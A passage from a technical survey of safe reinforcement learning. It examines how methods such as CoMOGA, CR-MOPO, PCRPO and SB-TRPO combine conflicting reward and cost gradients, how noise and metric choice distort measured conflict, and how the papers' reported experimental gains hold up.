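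This is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. Meeting the requirements often takes a step longer than ε, in which case CoMOGA shortens the step to ε and keeps its direction. For example, two perpendicular reward gradients with weights of 1 require a step of length 1.41ε. In the three-gradient example above, with both costs at their limits, CoMOGA moves along (0, 0, 1), the joint solution.

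If any cost is over its limit, CoMOGA drops the reward requirements and takes the shortest step that brings all predicted costs within their limits. Suppose all three costs in the driving case exceed their limits by the same amount δ. The recovery step is then 5δ(g_1 + g_3). It gives no weight to the duplicate g_2, corrects lane keeping and minimum speed exactly, and slightly overcorrects the collision cost. Because g_1 and g_3 conflict, the step has length 3.2δ, whereas a step correcting a single violated cost would have length δ. Kim and colleagues state that their update never conflicts with any reward, but this holds only when all costs are within their limits, since a recovery step ignores reward and can lower it.

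If ε were below 3.2δ, no permitted step could correct all three costs at once. Gradient integration, an earlier method that Kim, Lee and Oh proposed in 2023, deals with this kind of infeasibility. Kim and colleagues describe it as a way to start training from a policy that violates several constraints. Yao and colleagues object that it works only with algorithms based on TRPO, a trust-region method, and is hard to generalise, whereas GradS can be added to any Lagrangian method.

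CoMOGA can stop short of the optimum near a cost limit because it sets the update to zero when no step meets all the requirements. In the two-parameter problem where PCRPO got stuck, the cost is x² + y², the limit is 1 and the optimum is (1, 0). At (0.95, 0), with ε = 0.1 and a preference weight of 1, only a full step towards the optimum would meet the reward requirement. That step would raise the predicted cost by 0.19, but the current cost is only 0.10 below the limit, so the policy stops at a cost of 0.90. The gap shrinks as ε does, and lowering the reward requirement whenever no step meets all the requirements would close it.

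For finite state and action spaces, Kim and colleagues prove that a modified version of CoMOGA converges to a policy that meets all limits and is not dominated by any other such policy. The proof covers updates of a certain form. These updates multiply the weights on the cost gradients by the step size while all limits hold, and the weights on the reward gradients by the step size when a limit is broken. Because the step size shrinks to zero during training, late updates follow almost purely reward gradients or almost purely cost gradients. The guarantee therefore applies to a method that ends up switching between rewards and costs, and it provides little support for the joint step that makes CoMOGA attractive.

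Kim and colleagues report that CoMOGA met the constraints on all their tasks. In a toy problem, it reached the set of optimal trade-offs from every starting point, while a fixed weighted sum of the objectives failed to do so from some of them. They consider avoiding gradient conflict especially important for two-legged and humanoid robots, which easily learn poor behaviors such as frequent falling. CoMOGA trains a single policy that takes the preference weights as an input, so the user can choose a trade-off after training.

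### Blending rewards while switching between costs

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel et al., 2025) introduces CR-MOPO (constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimization), which resolves conflicts among rewards and handles costs with CRPO's switching rule. A reward step combines all the reward gradients, and a cost step reduces any one cost that exceeds its limit.

The combination rule is a relative of CAGrad. It looks for the direction d that maximises

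min_i ξ_i (g_i · d) − (ψ_1/2) dᵀFd − (ψ_2/2)|d − g_0|²

where ξ_i is the user's weight on reward i, F is the Fisher matrix, and g_0 is the weighted sum of the reward gradients. The second term, which CAGrad doesn't have, limits the change in the policy's behaviour. Noise in the sampled gradients also affects the weights that this rule computes, which biases the combined update, so the algorithm can smooth the weights over successive steps.

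Reducing one cost at a time is slow when costs conflict. In the driving case, a step of length 1 along g_1 lowers the lane-keeping cost by 1 and raises the minimum-speed cost by 0.8. A step of length 1 along g_3 then lowers the minimum-speed cost by 1 and raises the lane-keeping cost by 0.8. Together, the two steps lower each cost by 0.2, an average of 0.1 per step. A single step of the same length along g_1 + g_3 would lower each cost by 0.32.

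The framework's theorem covers the same setting as CRPO's and gives the same 1/√T rate for how far each cost exceeds its limit. The stated rate doesn't depend on the number of constraints or on which violated cost the algorithm picks. For reward, Gu and colleagues bound the smallest weighted shortfall from an optimal safe policy over all possible weights. Putting all the weight on a single reward always attains this minimum, so the bound only ensures that the returned policy nearly matches the optimal safe policy on at least one reward. The returned policy could do much worse on the others.

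In simulation, CR-MOPO outperformed LP3, an earlier method for handling several rewards under constraints. On a walking task, it scored over 600 for movement and over 800 for height, compared with roughly 250 and 800 for LP3. On a humanoid task with two movement rewards, it scored about 600 and at least 400, compared with around 400 and 300 for LP3. Gu and colleagues also report that CR-MOPO achieved better reward and safety on two speed-limited tasks than PCPO and P3O, two methods for single-reward problems.

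Gu and colleagues' most relevant experiment for reward–cost conflict tests CR-MOPO-S, a variant of CR-MOPO that also treats the cost as an objective while the policy is within its limit. On a simulated running robot with a limit of 0.005 per step, the variant obtained more reward and stayed within the limit more reliably than CR-MOPO, and both did better than CRPO. Gu and colleagues compare the variant to a runner who keeps away from the edge of the road and so seldom has to stop and correct course. The result supports blending over pure switching, though only on a single task. The variant would presumably lose its advantage where the limit is generous, because it would keep reducing cost that the limit allows.

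The paper lists only one cost limit per task, so these experiments test several rewards against one constraint. They don't show how the rule of picking any violated cost performs when the costs conflict with each other.

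## Whether the measured conflict can be trusted

The rules for combining g_r and g_c assume that both gradients are exact. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from a limited batch of trajectories, may measure the angle between them in the wrong metric, and often passes the combined gradient to an optimiser that changes its direction. Any of these can turn a step that should help both goals into one that harms one or both.

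### Noise hides conflict

Suppose g_r and g_c both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. A run estimates each from a separate batch, so the errors are independent. Let ν be the noise level, defined as the average squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

Independent errors average out of the inner product, which stays at −0.8. They don't average out of the lengths, because a random error tends to make a vector longer, and the squared length of each estimate averages 1 + ν. With many parameters, the measured cosine is therefore close to

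cos φ / (1 + ν)

| Noise level ν | Measured cosine | Measured angle | Share of the conflict that projecting g_r removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 143° | 100% |
| 0.1 | −0.73 | 137° | 91% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 114° | 50% |
| 10 | −0.07 | 94° | 9% |

The last column follows from the same calculation. One-sided projection removes the part of the estimated g_r that points against the estimated g_c. When ν is 10, the estimated g_c is mostly error, so removing that part hardly changes the step's effect on the true cost. The projected step should leave cost unchanged, but it raises cost 91% as fast as an unprojected reward step would.

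Noise degrades symmetric projection in the same way. For the gradients g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), the exact step has inner products of 1 with g_r and 0.5 with g_c. At a noise level of 10, the average step has inner products of about 1 and 0.05, so nine tenths of the cost reduction is lost. If g_r were twice as long, the average step at this noise level would raise cost. Reducing the noise level ν by a factor of ten requires ten times as much data.

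The sign of the measured cosine is more reliable than its size, at least if the noise spreads evenly over many parameters. The largest policy networks that Wagner and colleagues train have roughly 10,000 parameters. If the noise spread evenly over all of them, the measured inner product would vary around −0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the test would almost never miss the conflict. But gradient noise tends to concentrate in far fewer directions. If it were spread over only 100 directions, the standard deviation would be about 1.1, and 23% of batches would show no conflict.

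If the true gradients are perpendicular, the sign of their measured dot product is random, and about half of all batches appear to show a conflict. These false conflicts do little harm to PCRPO, because its projected and plain averages are identical at 90 degrees and barely differ at 91. They matter more for ESPO, which collects extra samples inside its band whenever the measured angle exceeds 90 degrees, even slightly. They also make a raw count of conflicts hard to interpret, since noise alone would produce a rate of about 50%.

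### When both gradients come from the same batch

Most algorithms estimate both gradients from the same trajectories, so the errors in the two estimates are not independent. Each sampled action contributes the same vector, ∇ log π, to both estimates, scaled by A_r for g_r and by −A_c for g_c. If the actions that happen to look rewarding in a batch also happen to look costly, the two errors point in opposite directions.

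Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, from −1 to 1. If the noise level is the same for both gradients, the measured cosine becomes approximately

(cos φ + νρ) / (1 + ν)

When ν is 10, the correlation ρ between the errors has ten times as much weight in the measured cosine as the true cosine does. With ρ = −0.2, perpendicular gradients have a measured cosine of −0.18, which looks like mild conflict. With ρ = 0.2, gradients with a true cosine of −0.8 have a measured cosine of 0.11, which looks like agreement.

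Episode length is one plausible source of false conflict. Suppose a robot sometimes falls early for reasons unrelated to its latest actions. Longer episodes then bring more reward and more cost, so a simple estimate based on total returns attributes both to every action in those episodes. The errors in g_r and g_c then oppose each other even if the true gradients don't. Subtracting a good estimate of the expected return removes much of this effect.

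Shared errors can also help. For the toy robot that chooses each gait a third of the time, with exact advantages, ρ is −0.80, the same as the true cosine, so the formula gives −0.80 at any noise level. This match is a coincidence of the toy problem, but a similar one makes the redundancy test in GradS workable. With independent errors and ν = 10, two costs with a true cosine of 0.95 would have a measured cosine of 0.09, far below any sensible threshold for redundancy. Near-copies of one cost, measured on the same batch, have nearly the same errors, so their measured cosine stays high.

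Researchers can remove the effect of shared errors by splitting each batch in half without dividing any episode. They estimate g_r from the first half and g_c from the second, compute the inner product, then repeat with the halves swapped and average the two results. The errors in g_r and g_c are then independent within each inner product, though each estimate is noisier than one from the full batch.

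### Bias in the combined step

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise biases the combined step in MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad, even when each gradient estimate is unbiased. All three methods multiply the gradients by weights that they calculate from the same noisy gradients, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. When a method follows a single unbiased gradient estimate instead, the errors cancel on average over many steps.

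Their example has two parameters and two losses. If the first loss is minus the reward and the second is the cost, then at the point (0, 0.4) the true gradients are g_r = (−6, −0.8) and g_c = (6, −0.8). They nearly oppose each other, but both point slightly downwards, so MGDA's exact step is (0, −0.8). Each estimate takes one of two values with equal probability, independently of the other:

| Estimate of g_r | Estimate of g_c | MGDA step | PCGrad step (averaged) |
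|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 3.2) | (2, 3.2) | (0, 3.2) | (0, 3.2) |
| (−2, 3.2) | (10, −4.8) | (0.86, 1.29) | (2.95, 2.48) |
| (−10, −4.8) | (2, 3.2) | (−0.86, 1.29) | (−2.95, 2.48) |
| (−10, −4.8) | (10, −4.8) | (0, −4.8) | (0, −7.80) |
| *Average* | | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0.09) |

On average, both rules move the policy upwards, which lowers the reward and raises the cost. This happens because MGDA gives more weight to the shorter gradient, here 76%, and the shorter estimates are the ones that point the wrong way (see the two middle rows). The plain average of the two gradients does not have this bias and moves the policy downwards, as it should.

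Zhou and colleagues built the example to make the point, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real run reverses direction. The example also depends on the errors in the two estimates being independent. If both estimates always came from the same draw, only the first and last rows would occur, and both rules would move downwards on average. In their experiments, the advantage of their correction grew as the batches shrank, as we would expect if noise causes the problem.

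### Three corrections

The oldest remedy is to enlarge the batch as training proceeds. Liu and Vicente proved that a stochastic version of MGDA converges when the batch size grows linearly with the number of iterations. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) improves the known rate for such batches and drops the assumption that the gradients are bounded. But the batches still have to grow, so in reinforcement learning each update needs more episodes than the last. Fernando, Shen and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) that growing the batch may be infeasible.

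Zhou and colleagues average the weights instead. In the notation of *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024), the weights for step k are

λ_k = β_k λ_{k−1} + (1 − β_k) λ_k(ξ)

where λ_k(ξ) are the weights calculated from the current batch. If β_k is close to 1, the current batch hardly affects its own weights, so most of the bias disappears. In the example above, the averaged weights would be equal by symmetry, and the step would point downwards.

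Fernnado and colleagues average the gradients. Their method, MoCo (multi-objective gradient correction), keeps a running estimate y of each gradient and updates it with each new sample h:

y ← y − β (y − h)

MoCo also adjusts the weights gradually, using the running estimates. In a two-loss toy problem with artificial noise, it reached the set of optimal trade-offs from all three starting points, while PCGrad, CAGrad and stochastic MGDA each failed from some. Its most general guarantee is weak, because the number of samples needed for an accuracy of ε grows like ε^(−12). This falls to ε^(−2) in the best case if the objectives are bounded, as they are in a discounted CMDP with bounded rewards and costs.

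For a problem with a cost limit, averaging the gradients seems better than averaging the weights. Weight averaging removes the link between the weights and the current batch, but the weights being averaged are still computed from gradients that noise has lengthened. In the example with g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), symmetric projection should give g_c 1.33 times the weight of g_r. When ν is 10, the averaged ratio is close to 1.04, so the cost barely falls. That is fine if any Pareto-stationary point is acceptable, but a safe policy needs a particular amount of cost reduction. Averaging the gradients reduces their noise, so the weights computed from them approach the right values. Both kinds of averaging introduce a lag, because the old estimates describe earlier policies.

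### PCRPO's remedy

Gu and colleagues acknowledge the bias in their paper on PCRPO, citing Zhou and colleagues, and propose training the critic for longer to remedy it. The critic is a learned function that predicts future reward or cost, and the algorithm uses it to estimate advantages. Gu and colleagues argue that with enough critic updates the variance of the natural policy gradient approaches zero, so the weights and gradients become accurate together.

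This works in the setting the theory covers, a softmax policy with finitely many states and actions. There, an update can add a multiple of the critic's predicted future reward directly to each action's score. The critic is then the only source of error, and training it more on fresh samples removes that error.

A neural-network policy has a second source of error that critic training doesn't reduce. The algorithm averages A ∇ log π over the states and actions in the batch, and that average varies from batch to batch even if every advantage is exact. For the toy robot with equal probabilities, a perfect critic and a batch of N choices still leave a noise level of 1/N in each gradient. A large network that visits many different states will usually need far more samples to reach the same level. Longer critic training reduces only part of the noise, and reducing the rest requires larger batches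 or averaging. Gu and colleagues later added weight smoothing to CR-MOPO, which suggests that they did not think longer critic training was always enough.

### Projecting natural gradients

PCRPO applies its projection formulas to natural gradients, which are ordinary gradients multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, but the formulas as printed use the ordinary inner product. With this combination, a projected step is no longer guaranteed to help both reward and safety, even with unlimited data.

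Let n_r = F⁻¹g_r and n_c = F⁻¹g_c be the natural gradients. To first order, a step d changes the reward by g_r · d, which equals n_rᵀFd. It does not equal n_r · d unless F is the identity matrix. Take

F = diag(1, 10), n_r = (1, −0.1), n_c = (−1, 0.5)

so the ordinary gradients are g_r = (1, −1) and g_c = (−1, 5). The ordinary inner product of n_r and n_c is −1 − 0.05 = −1.05, and their squared lengths are 1.01 and 1.25. Symmetric projection then gives

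n_r⁺ = n_r + (1.05/1.25) n_c = (0.160, 0.320)

n_c⁺ = n_c + (1.05/1.01) n_r = (0.040, 0.396)

d = ½(n_r⁺ + n_c⁺) = (0.100, 0.358)

The change in reward per unit of step size is g_r · d = 0.100 − 0.358 = −0.258, so the step lowers reward.

The correction is to replace every inner product u · v with uᵀFv. The inner product of the natural gradients becomes −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the squared lengths become 1.1 and 3.5:

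n_r⁺ = n_r + (1.5/3.5) n_c = (0.571, 0.114)

n_c⁺ = n_c + (1.5/1.1) n_r = (0.364, 0.364)

d = (0.468, 0.239)

Now g_r · d = 0.229 and g_c · d = 0.727, so the step helps both goals. If w is the weight on cost reduction per unit of n_r, both goals improve when w is between 0.43 and 0.73. The Euclidean projection gives w = 0.90, and the Fisher-weighted projection gives w = 0.60.

The angle depends on the metric too. The angle between the natural gradients is 159 degrees in the ordinary metric and 140 degrees in the Fisher metric, while the angle between the ordinary gradients is 146 degrees. The sign of the inner product can also change. With the same F, the natural gradients (1, −0.3) and (1, 0.5) have an ordinary inner product of 0.85, which suggests agreement, but their Fisher-weighted inner product is −0.5, so a natural-gradient step for reward would raise cost.

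The correction takes almost no extra computation, because n_rᵀFn_c equals g_r · n_c. An algorithm that has both the ordinary and the natural gradients can compute all the inner products it needs without multiplying by F again. SB-TRPO already sets its weights by comparing ordinary gradients with natural-gradient steps, and Li and colleagues use the corresponding metric for actions. Practical methods only approximate F⁻¹g, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal of F for stability, but the mixed product g_c · d still gives the first-order effect on cost of whatever step d they take.

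### What the optimiser changes

Many policy-gradient implementations pass their gradients to Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's past gradient sizes. This rescaling can turn a step that helps both goals into one that doesn't. For a reward gradient g_r = (2, 0) and a cost-reducing direction g_c = (−1, 1), symmetric projection gives the step (0.5, 1), which helps both goals. If Adam scales the first parameter more than twice as strongly as the second, the step raises cost. Adam's first step moves each parameter by the same amount, so it turns (0.5, 1) into a multiple of (1, 1), which leaves cost unchanged to first order.

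Adam's momentum also mixes earlier updates into each new one. If the algorithm follows g_r alone for many iterations and then enters the slack band, the first blended steps still contain some of the old reward direction. After a long run of cost steps, they contain some of the old cost direction instead.

Another adjustment is advantage normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Dividing the reward and cost advantages by their own standard deviations changes the relative lengths of the gradients but not the angle between them, so it affects the combined direction in the same way as a change of reward units.

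Normalisation can greatly magnify the cost gradient when costs are rare. If a cost of 1 occurs in one step out of 10,000 and the advantages reflect only immediate costs, their standard deviation is about 0.01, so normalisation makes the cost gradient 100 times longer. The gradient can then push a nearly safe policy towards safety as strongly as it pushes a dangerous one. If a batch contains no costs, the normalised cost gradient may consist entirely of magnified critic errors.

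Unlike sampling noise, those critic errors remain when batches get larger. Li and colleagues note that learning from stored experience tends to make critics overestimate future reward and underestimate future cost. To counter this, they have the critics predict a range of outcomes, then discard the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions. Even if the measured angle is right, underestimating cost makes the constraint residual look smaller than it is, so PCRPO may follow the reward gradient when it should blend the two gradients, and BSPG may push the policy towards a limit it has already passed.

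Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO with two advantage estimators on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. With the safety bias β at 0.75, SB-TRPO completed 66% of episodes without a violation when it calculated advantages from observed returns, and 40% when it used a learned critic. The critic version earned more reward, and raising β to 0.8 increased its share of violation-free episodes to 62%. Two implementations of the same conflict rule can therefore reach quite different trade-offs between reward and safety, so comparisons between rules need to use the same estimator.

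### Angles in safe reinforcement-learning runs

Wagner and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. On Car Circle, where a simulated car earns reward for circling inside a boundary, they recorded the angle between each policy update and the two estimated gradients. Most SB-TRPO updates were 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient and well below 75 degrees from the cost-descent gradient. The updates of CPO and C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, were mostly 90 degrees or more from the reward gradient, because these methods only reduce cost much of the time.

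This supports the claim that SB-TRPO leaves room to improve reward. It is weaker evidence of how much SB-TRPO compromises between reward and cost, because even a step exactly along the natural gradient can be at a large angle to the ordinary gradient. In the two-parameter Fisher example, n_c is 52 degrees from g_c, although it is the best direction for cost in the Fisher metric. An angle of 60 or 70 degrees therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the update sacrifices one goal for the other.

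With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO's update raises reward to first order only if the natural gradients are less than about 104 degrees apart. Most of its updates pointed towards higher reward, so strong measured conflict must have been uncommon in those runs. Reward and safety may mostly agree on Car Circle, or noise may have hidden the conflict. When ν is 10 and the errors are independent, even exactly opposite gradients appear only about 95 degrees apart.

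The CPO results are ambiguous for a similar reason. When CPO reduces cost alone, its update is the natural cost step, and an angle above 90 degrees between this step and g_r means true conflict in the Fisher metric. But two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also form an angle close to 90 degrees.

Wagner and colleagues also checked how well their approximations predicted the effect of each update. The predicted cost reductions were accurate, but the predicted reward gains were too low. They used the same samples that produced the gradients, so the comparison tests whether the step was short enough for the approximations to hold, not whether the gradients were right. Elsewhere, they attribute some deviations from their theory to noise. In a swimming task, some updates failed to reduce cost immediately, and in the navigation tasks, where only touching a hazard incurs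 a cost, most updates contain little information about near misses.

No published safe reinforcement-learning study appears to report how often the reward and cost gradients conflict. The closest figure comes from Li and colleagues, whose exploration rule was rarely active, but it concerns gradients with respect to actions and covers only states with an estimated cost above the limit. The gap is surprising for methods whose main purpose is to resolve gradient conflict.

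### The challenge from tuned scalarisation

Methods for resolving gradient conflicts have been studied for longer in multi-task learning, where two studies from 2022 found that they add little. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods with minimising the sum of the task losses. On three image benchmarks, none of the methods clearly beat the sum.

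Kurin and colleagues also ran reinforcement-learning experiments, which are more relevant here. They trained simulated robot arms on sets of 10 and 50 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat the plain sum on this benchmark. After Kurin and colleagues enlarged the store of past experience, penalised large policy weights and changed how rewards were normalised, no method did significantly better than the plain sum. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but a run with PCGrad or MGDA took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

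Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the fixed weights. They trained translation models from English into two languages at once and traced the achievable trade-offs by changing each language's share of the training data. PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods all gave results on the same trade-off curve. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

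The two papers explain their results differently. Kurin and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the specialised methods act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. PCGrad and MGDA can stop at any point where two gradients oppose each other, so they may optimise the training losses less completely, much as stopping early would. Xin and colleagues attribute many reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. In their experiments, the standard deviation caused by the choice of a coarse grid of learning rates was 6 to 7 times that caused by the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore doesn't show that a method is better if the search over learning rates was coarse.

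Noise is a third possible explanation, at least for PCGrad. Errors that lengthen the estimated gradients make its weights more equal, so on small batches it may do little more than add the gradients. This would fit the nearly constant weights that Xin and colleagues observed, though neither study tested this explanation. The experiments used noisy gradients, and projection might do better with cleaner ones, but most users have noisy gradients too.

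Some later work on gradient manipulation does not answer the challenge. *PSMGD* (2024) cites both studies when it introduces scalarisation, then states the view they dispute, that scalarisation converges slowly and performs poorly because objectives may conflict. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings in which the plain sum fails, and safe reinforcement learning is a natural candidate. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their comparison on a problem with a cost limit.

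### What carries over to a problem with a cost limit

The central finding doesn't apply directly, because it concerns fixed weights. As in the toy robot example, a fixed penalty may be unable to produce the one trade-off that matches a cost limit.

The fair counterpart of tuned scalarisation is therefore a well-tuned Lagrangian method, which adapts its penalty weight to the constraint residual. The multi-task results give some reason to doubt that projection would beat such a method if both had the same tuning effort, advantage estimator and amount of data. Much of the apparent advantage in those results disappeared once the baseline was properly set up.

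The regularisation argument is less convincing in this setting. Stopping early at a point where the gradients oppose each other may help a classifier that would otherwise overfit, but in the two-parameter problem it left the policy stuck at a cost of 1.44, above the limit of 1.

Conflict also arises differently in multi-task learning, where tasks often compete for a network's capacity. Xin and colleagues found that a larger network improved the whole range of trade-offs. In safe reinforcement learning, an active cost limit causes conflict at the optimum however large the network is. Computing time is a much weaker objection here than in multi-task learning, because a problem with one reward and one cost needs two gradients rather than 50.

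The finding about learning rates probably applies fully to safe reinforcement learning. It doesn't depend on the absence of a limit, and reinforcement learning is at least as sensitive to such settings as supervised learning.

### Diagnostics to log

Most of the problems above show up in quantities that are easy to log during training. The most useful step is to split each batch by episode into halves A and B and compute the reward and cost gradients on each half. If the halves are the same size, averaging their gradients gives the full-batch gradients, so this takes little extra computation and no extra data.

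| Quantity to log | How to compute it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between halves | cosine between g_r from A and g_r from B, and the same for g_c | noise level; a value near 0 means mostly noise |
| Corrected conflict | average of g_r(A) · g_c(B) and g_r(B) · g_c(A), divided by √[(g_r(A) · g_r(B)) (g_c(A) · g_c(B))] | the cosine without the effects of lengthened estimates and shared errors |
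| Sign disagreement | share of updates in which A and B disagree on whether the gradients conflict | reliability of the 90-degree test |
| Conflict in the step's metric | g_c · n_r, if the method uses natural gradients | whether a reward step would raise cost |
| Effect of the actual step | inner products of the final parameter change with g_r and g_c from a fresh batch | damage from Adam, momentum, clipping or noise |
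| Weight on cost reduction | w for each update, next to the two ends of the range that helps both goals | whether the method adapts or behaves like fixed weights |
| Cost estimates | number of cost events in the batch, and the critic's predictions next to the observed costs | unreliable cost gradients and residuals |

For a single update, the denominator of the corrected conflict can be close to zero or involve the square root of a negative number, so it is better to average each inner product over 50 or 100 updates before dividing. The result then describes a stretch of training and cannot guide individual steps.

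Conflict rates are more informative when updates are grouped by constraint residual. Successful training should produce conflict close to an active limit, while conflict far above the limit means that reducing cost will probably reduce reward for a while. A single rate for the whole run would mix the two. The log should also record which rule the algorithm applied at each update, because a method that spends nearly all its time outside its slack band is mostly switching between reward and cost updates, regardless of its projection formula.

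A final check is to compare the predicted change in cost, −g_c · Δθ, where Δθ is the final parameter change, with the change measured on the next batch. Single comparisons are noisy, but the averages over many updates should roughly match. If they match on the batch used to compute the gradients but not on the next one, the gradients are too noisy. If they don't match even on the batch used to compute the gradients, the steps are too long or there is an error between the gradient and the update.

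## Reported gains over switching, and how to check them

Most papers on blending report that it beats switching or Lagrangian training, sometimes by a wide margin. But the methods usually differ from their baselines in several other ways too, such as the target cost level, the step length or the cost signal used for training, so a gain may not come from how they combine the gradients.

### PCRPO against CRPO

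Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with CRPO on two tasks from their own Safety-MuJoCo benchmark. In SafetyWalker, a two-legged robot earns reward for forward speed, and the safety constraint limits its energy use, measured by the squares of its control signals. In SafetyHumanoidStandup, a humanoid earns reward for the height it reaches, and the constraint limits control effort and forces on its body. Both tasks test whether an algorithm can keep effort within a budget. Unlike those of other tasks in the benchmark, their constraints don't cover poor health, such as falling.

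The table lists the settings for PCRPO's main experiments and its projection ablation:

| Task | Cost limit | Slack band | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyWalker | 40 | 35 to 45 | CRPO |
| SafetyHumanoidStandup | 1,200 | 900 to 1,500 | CRPO, one-sided projection |
| Hopper velocity | 25 | 16 to 25 | PCPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian |
| Ant velocity | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | PCPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian |
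| Swimmer velocity | 3.5 | everything below 3.5 | PCPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian |

Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO achieved much better reward and cost than CRPO on both tasks. They show only training curves, with no table of final values, and don't give the number of random seeds in the text, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the gains are.

PCRPO also maximised reward alone for the first 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. The paper doesn't make clear whether CRPO had the same delay before optimising safety. If it did not, PCRPO's extra reward may partly come from the delay, since early cost-only steps can limit the reward an agent reaches later. If it did, the experiment mainly tests how well each method brings a policy trained on reward alone back within the cost limit.

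Step length is another possible confound. For one slack setting, Gu and colleagues list a trust-region size of 0.01 for reward steps and 0.05 for blended steps above the limit. Step length grows with the square root of this number, so the blended steps are about 2.2 times as long. For the two-sided bands in the main comparison with CRPO, they list 0.01 for all reward updates but give no size for cost-only steps or for CRPO. If CRPO took longer steps, that alone would make its cost swing more.

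### The slack and projection ablations

Gu and colleagues also compared four slack settings on SafetyWalker, again with the 640,000-step delay. One blended the gradients whenever the cost exceeded the limit of 40. Another had a band from 40 to 60 that shrank during training. The last two had bands from 20 to 60, one fixed and one shrinking. They report that all four balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. The cost converged to the limit with the shrinking 20-to-60 band. With the fixed band, it converged "to the boundary", which seems to mean an edge of the band. If that was the upper edge, the policy's final cost was 50% over the limit.

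This ablation suggests that the band's schedule matters, but it can't isolate the effect of projection because all four versions project conflicting gradients. The first setting also used the larger trust region above the limit, so its results reflect step length as well as slack.

A second ablation, on SafetyHumanoidStandup, comes closer. It kept the band from 900 to 1,500 but replaced PCRPO's symmetric projection with what Gu and colleagues call gradient surgery. PCRPO did better than this version, named SCRPO, on both reward and safety. If SCRPO used PCGrad as originally defined, it combined the gradients the same way as PCRPO, so the gap must come from noise or some other difference in the code.

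If SCRPO used the one-sided formula printed in the paper, (g_r + g_c⁺)/2, it was a weak baseline, and its poorer safety is no surprise. When the gradients conflict, this update always reduces cost less than the plain average (g_r + g_c)/2 does. With gradients of equal length, it even raises cost once the angle between them exceeds 128 degrees, which the plain average never does. The ablation doesn't show that symmetric projection beats plain averaging, because Gu and colleagues did not test plain averaging under conflict.

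### Velocity tasks without CRPO

The other main experiments use simulated robots with a speed limit. Gu and colleagues ran PCRPO for 10 million steps against PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian, all from the OmniSafe library. PCPO and CUP use projection to bring updates back towards the constraint, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight. They did not include CRPO, so these experiments don't directly compare PCRPO with switching.

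In the reported Hopper results, PCRPO earned the most reward while staying safe, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian struggled to meet the safety limit. On the Ant task, PCRPO stayed within the limit and earned a reward comparable to the baselines. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, while PCPO was safe but earned less than PCRPO.

The band may explain some of the difference in safety. On Hopper, PCRPO begins to blend the reward and cost gradients at a cost of 16 and follows only the cost gradient above 25. A Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 has no such margin, so even if it works perfectly, its measured cost will hover around 25 and exceed it about half the time. Giving the baseline a limit of 20 would be an easy way to check whether PCRPO's margin is responsible. PCRPO's band also varies in width by task, from an eighth of the limit on either side for SafetyWalker to half the limit for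 Ant. Choosing these widths is a form of tuning, and the baselines should have a similar chance to be tuned.

The methods also used different learning rates, with 0.001 for PCRPO and PCPO and 0.0003 for CUP and PPO-Lagrangian. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a rate of 0.001 for all methods and no learning-rate decay for the baselines. PCRPO's advantage was larger this time, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian performed poorly.

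However, equal learning rates do not necessarily make the comparison fair. PCRPO and PCPO take policy steps whose length depends on the trust region, so the learning rate presumably affects only their critics. The rerun more than tripled the learning rate for CUP and PPO-Lagrangian, where it also controls the policy update. The first comparison is more informative because it used the original settings, which, as Gu and colleagues note, OmniSafe's developers had already tuned.

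### SB-TRPO at a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues provide much more detailed results. They trained SB-TRPO, which blends a reward step with a cost step, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks for 20 million steps with five seeds. They set the cost limit of every baseline to zero. Each cell below gives the average reward and the share of episodes without any violation:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
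|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 13 / 81% | 8.7 / 86% |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 79% | −1.6 / 77% | −0.65 / 78% | −0.47 / 59% |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 71% | −1.4 / 93% | −0.21 / 89% | −0.20 / 65% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 68% | −1.5 / 86% | 0.11 / 79% | 2.8 / 47% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 66% | −0.89 / 82% | 0.29 / 75% | 2.6 / 45% |
| Hopper velocity | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 160 / 60% | 890 / 58% |
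| Swimmer velocity | 49 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 21 / 33% | 40 / 57% |

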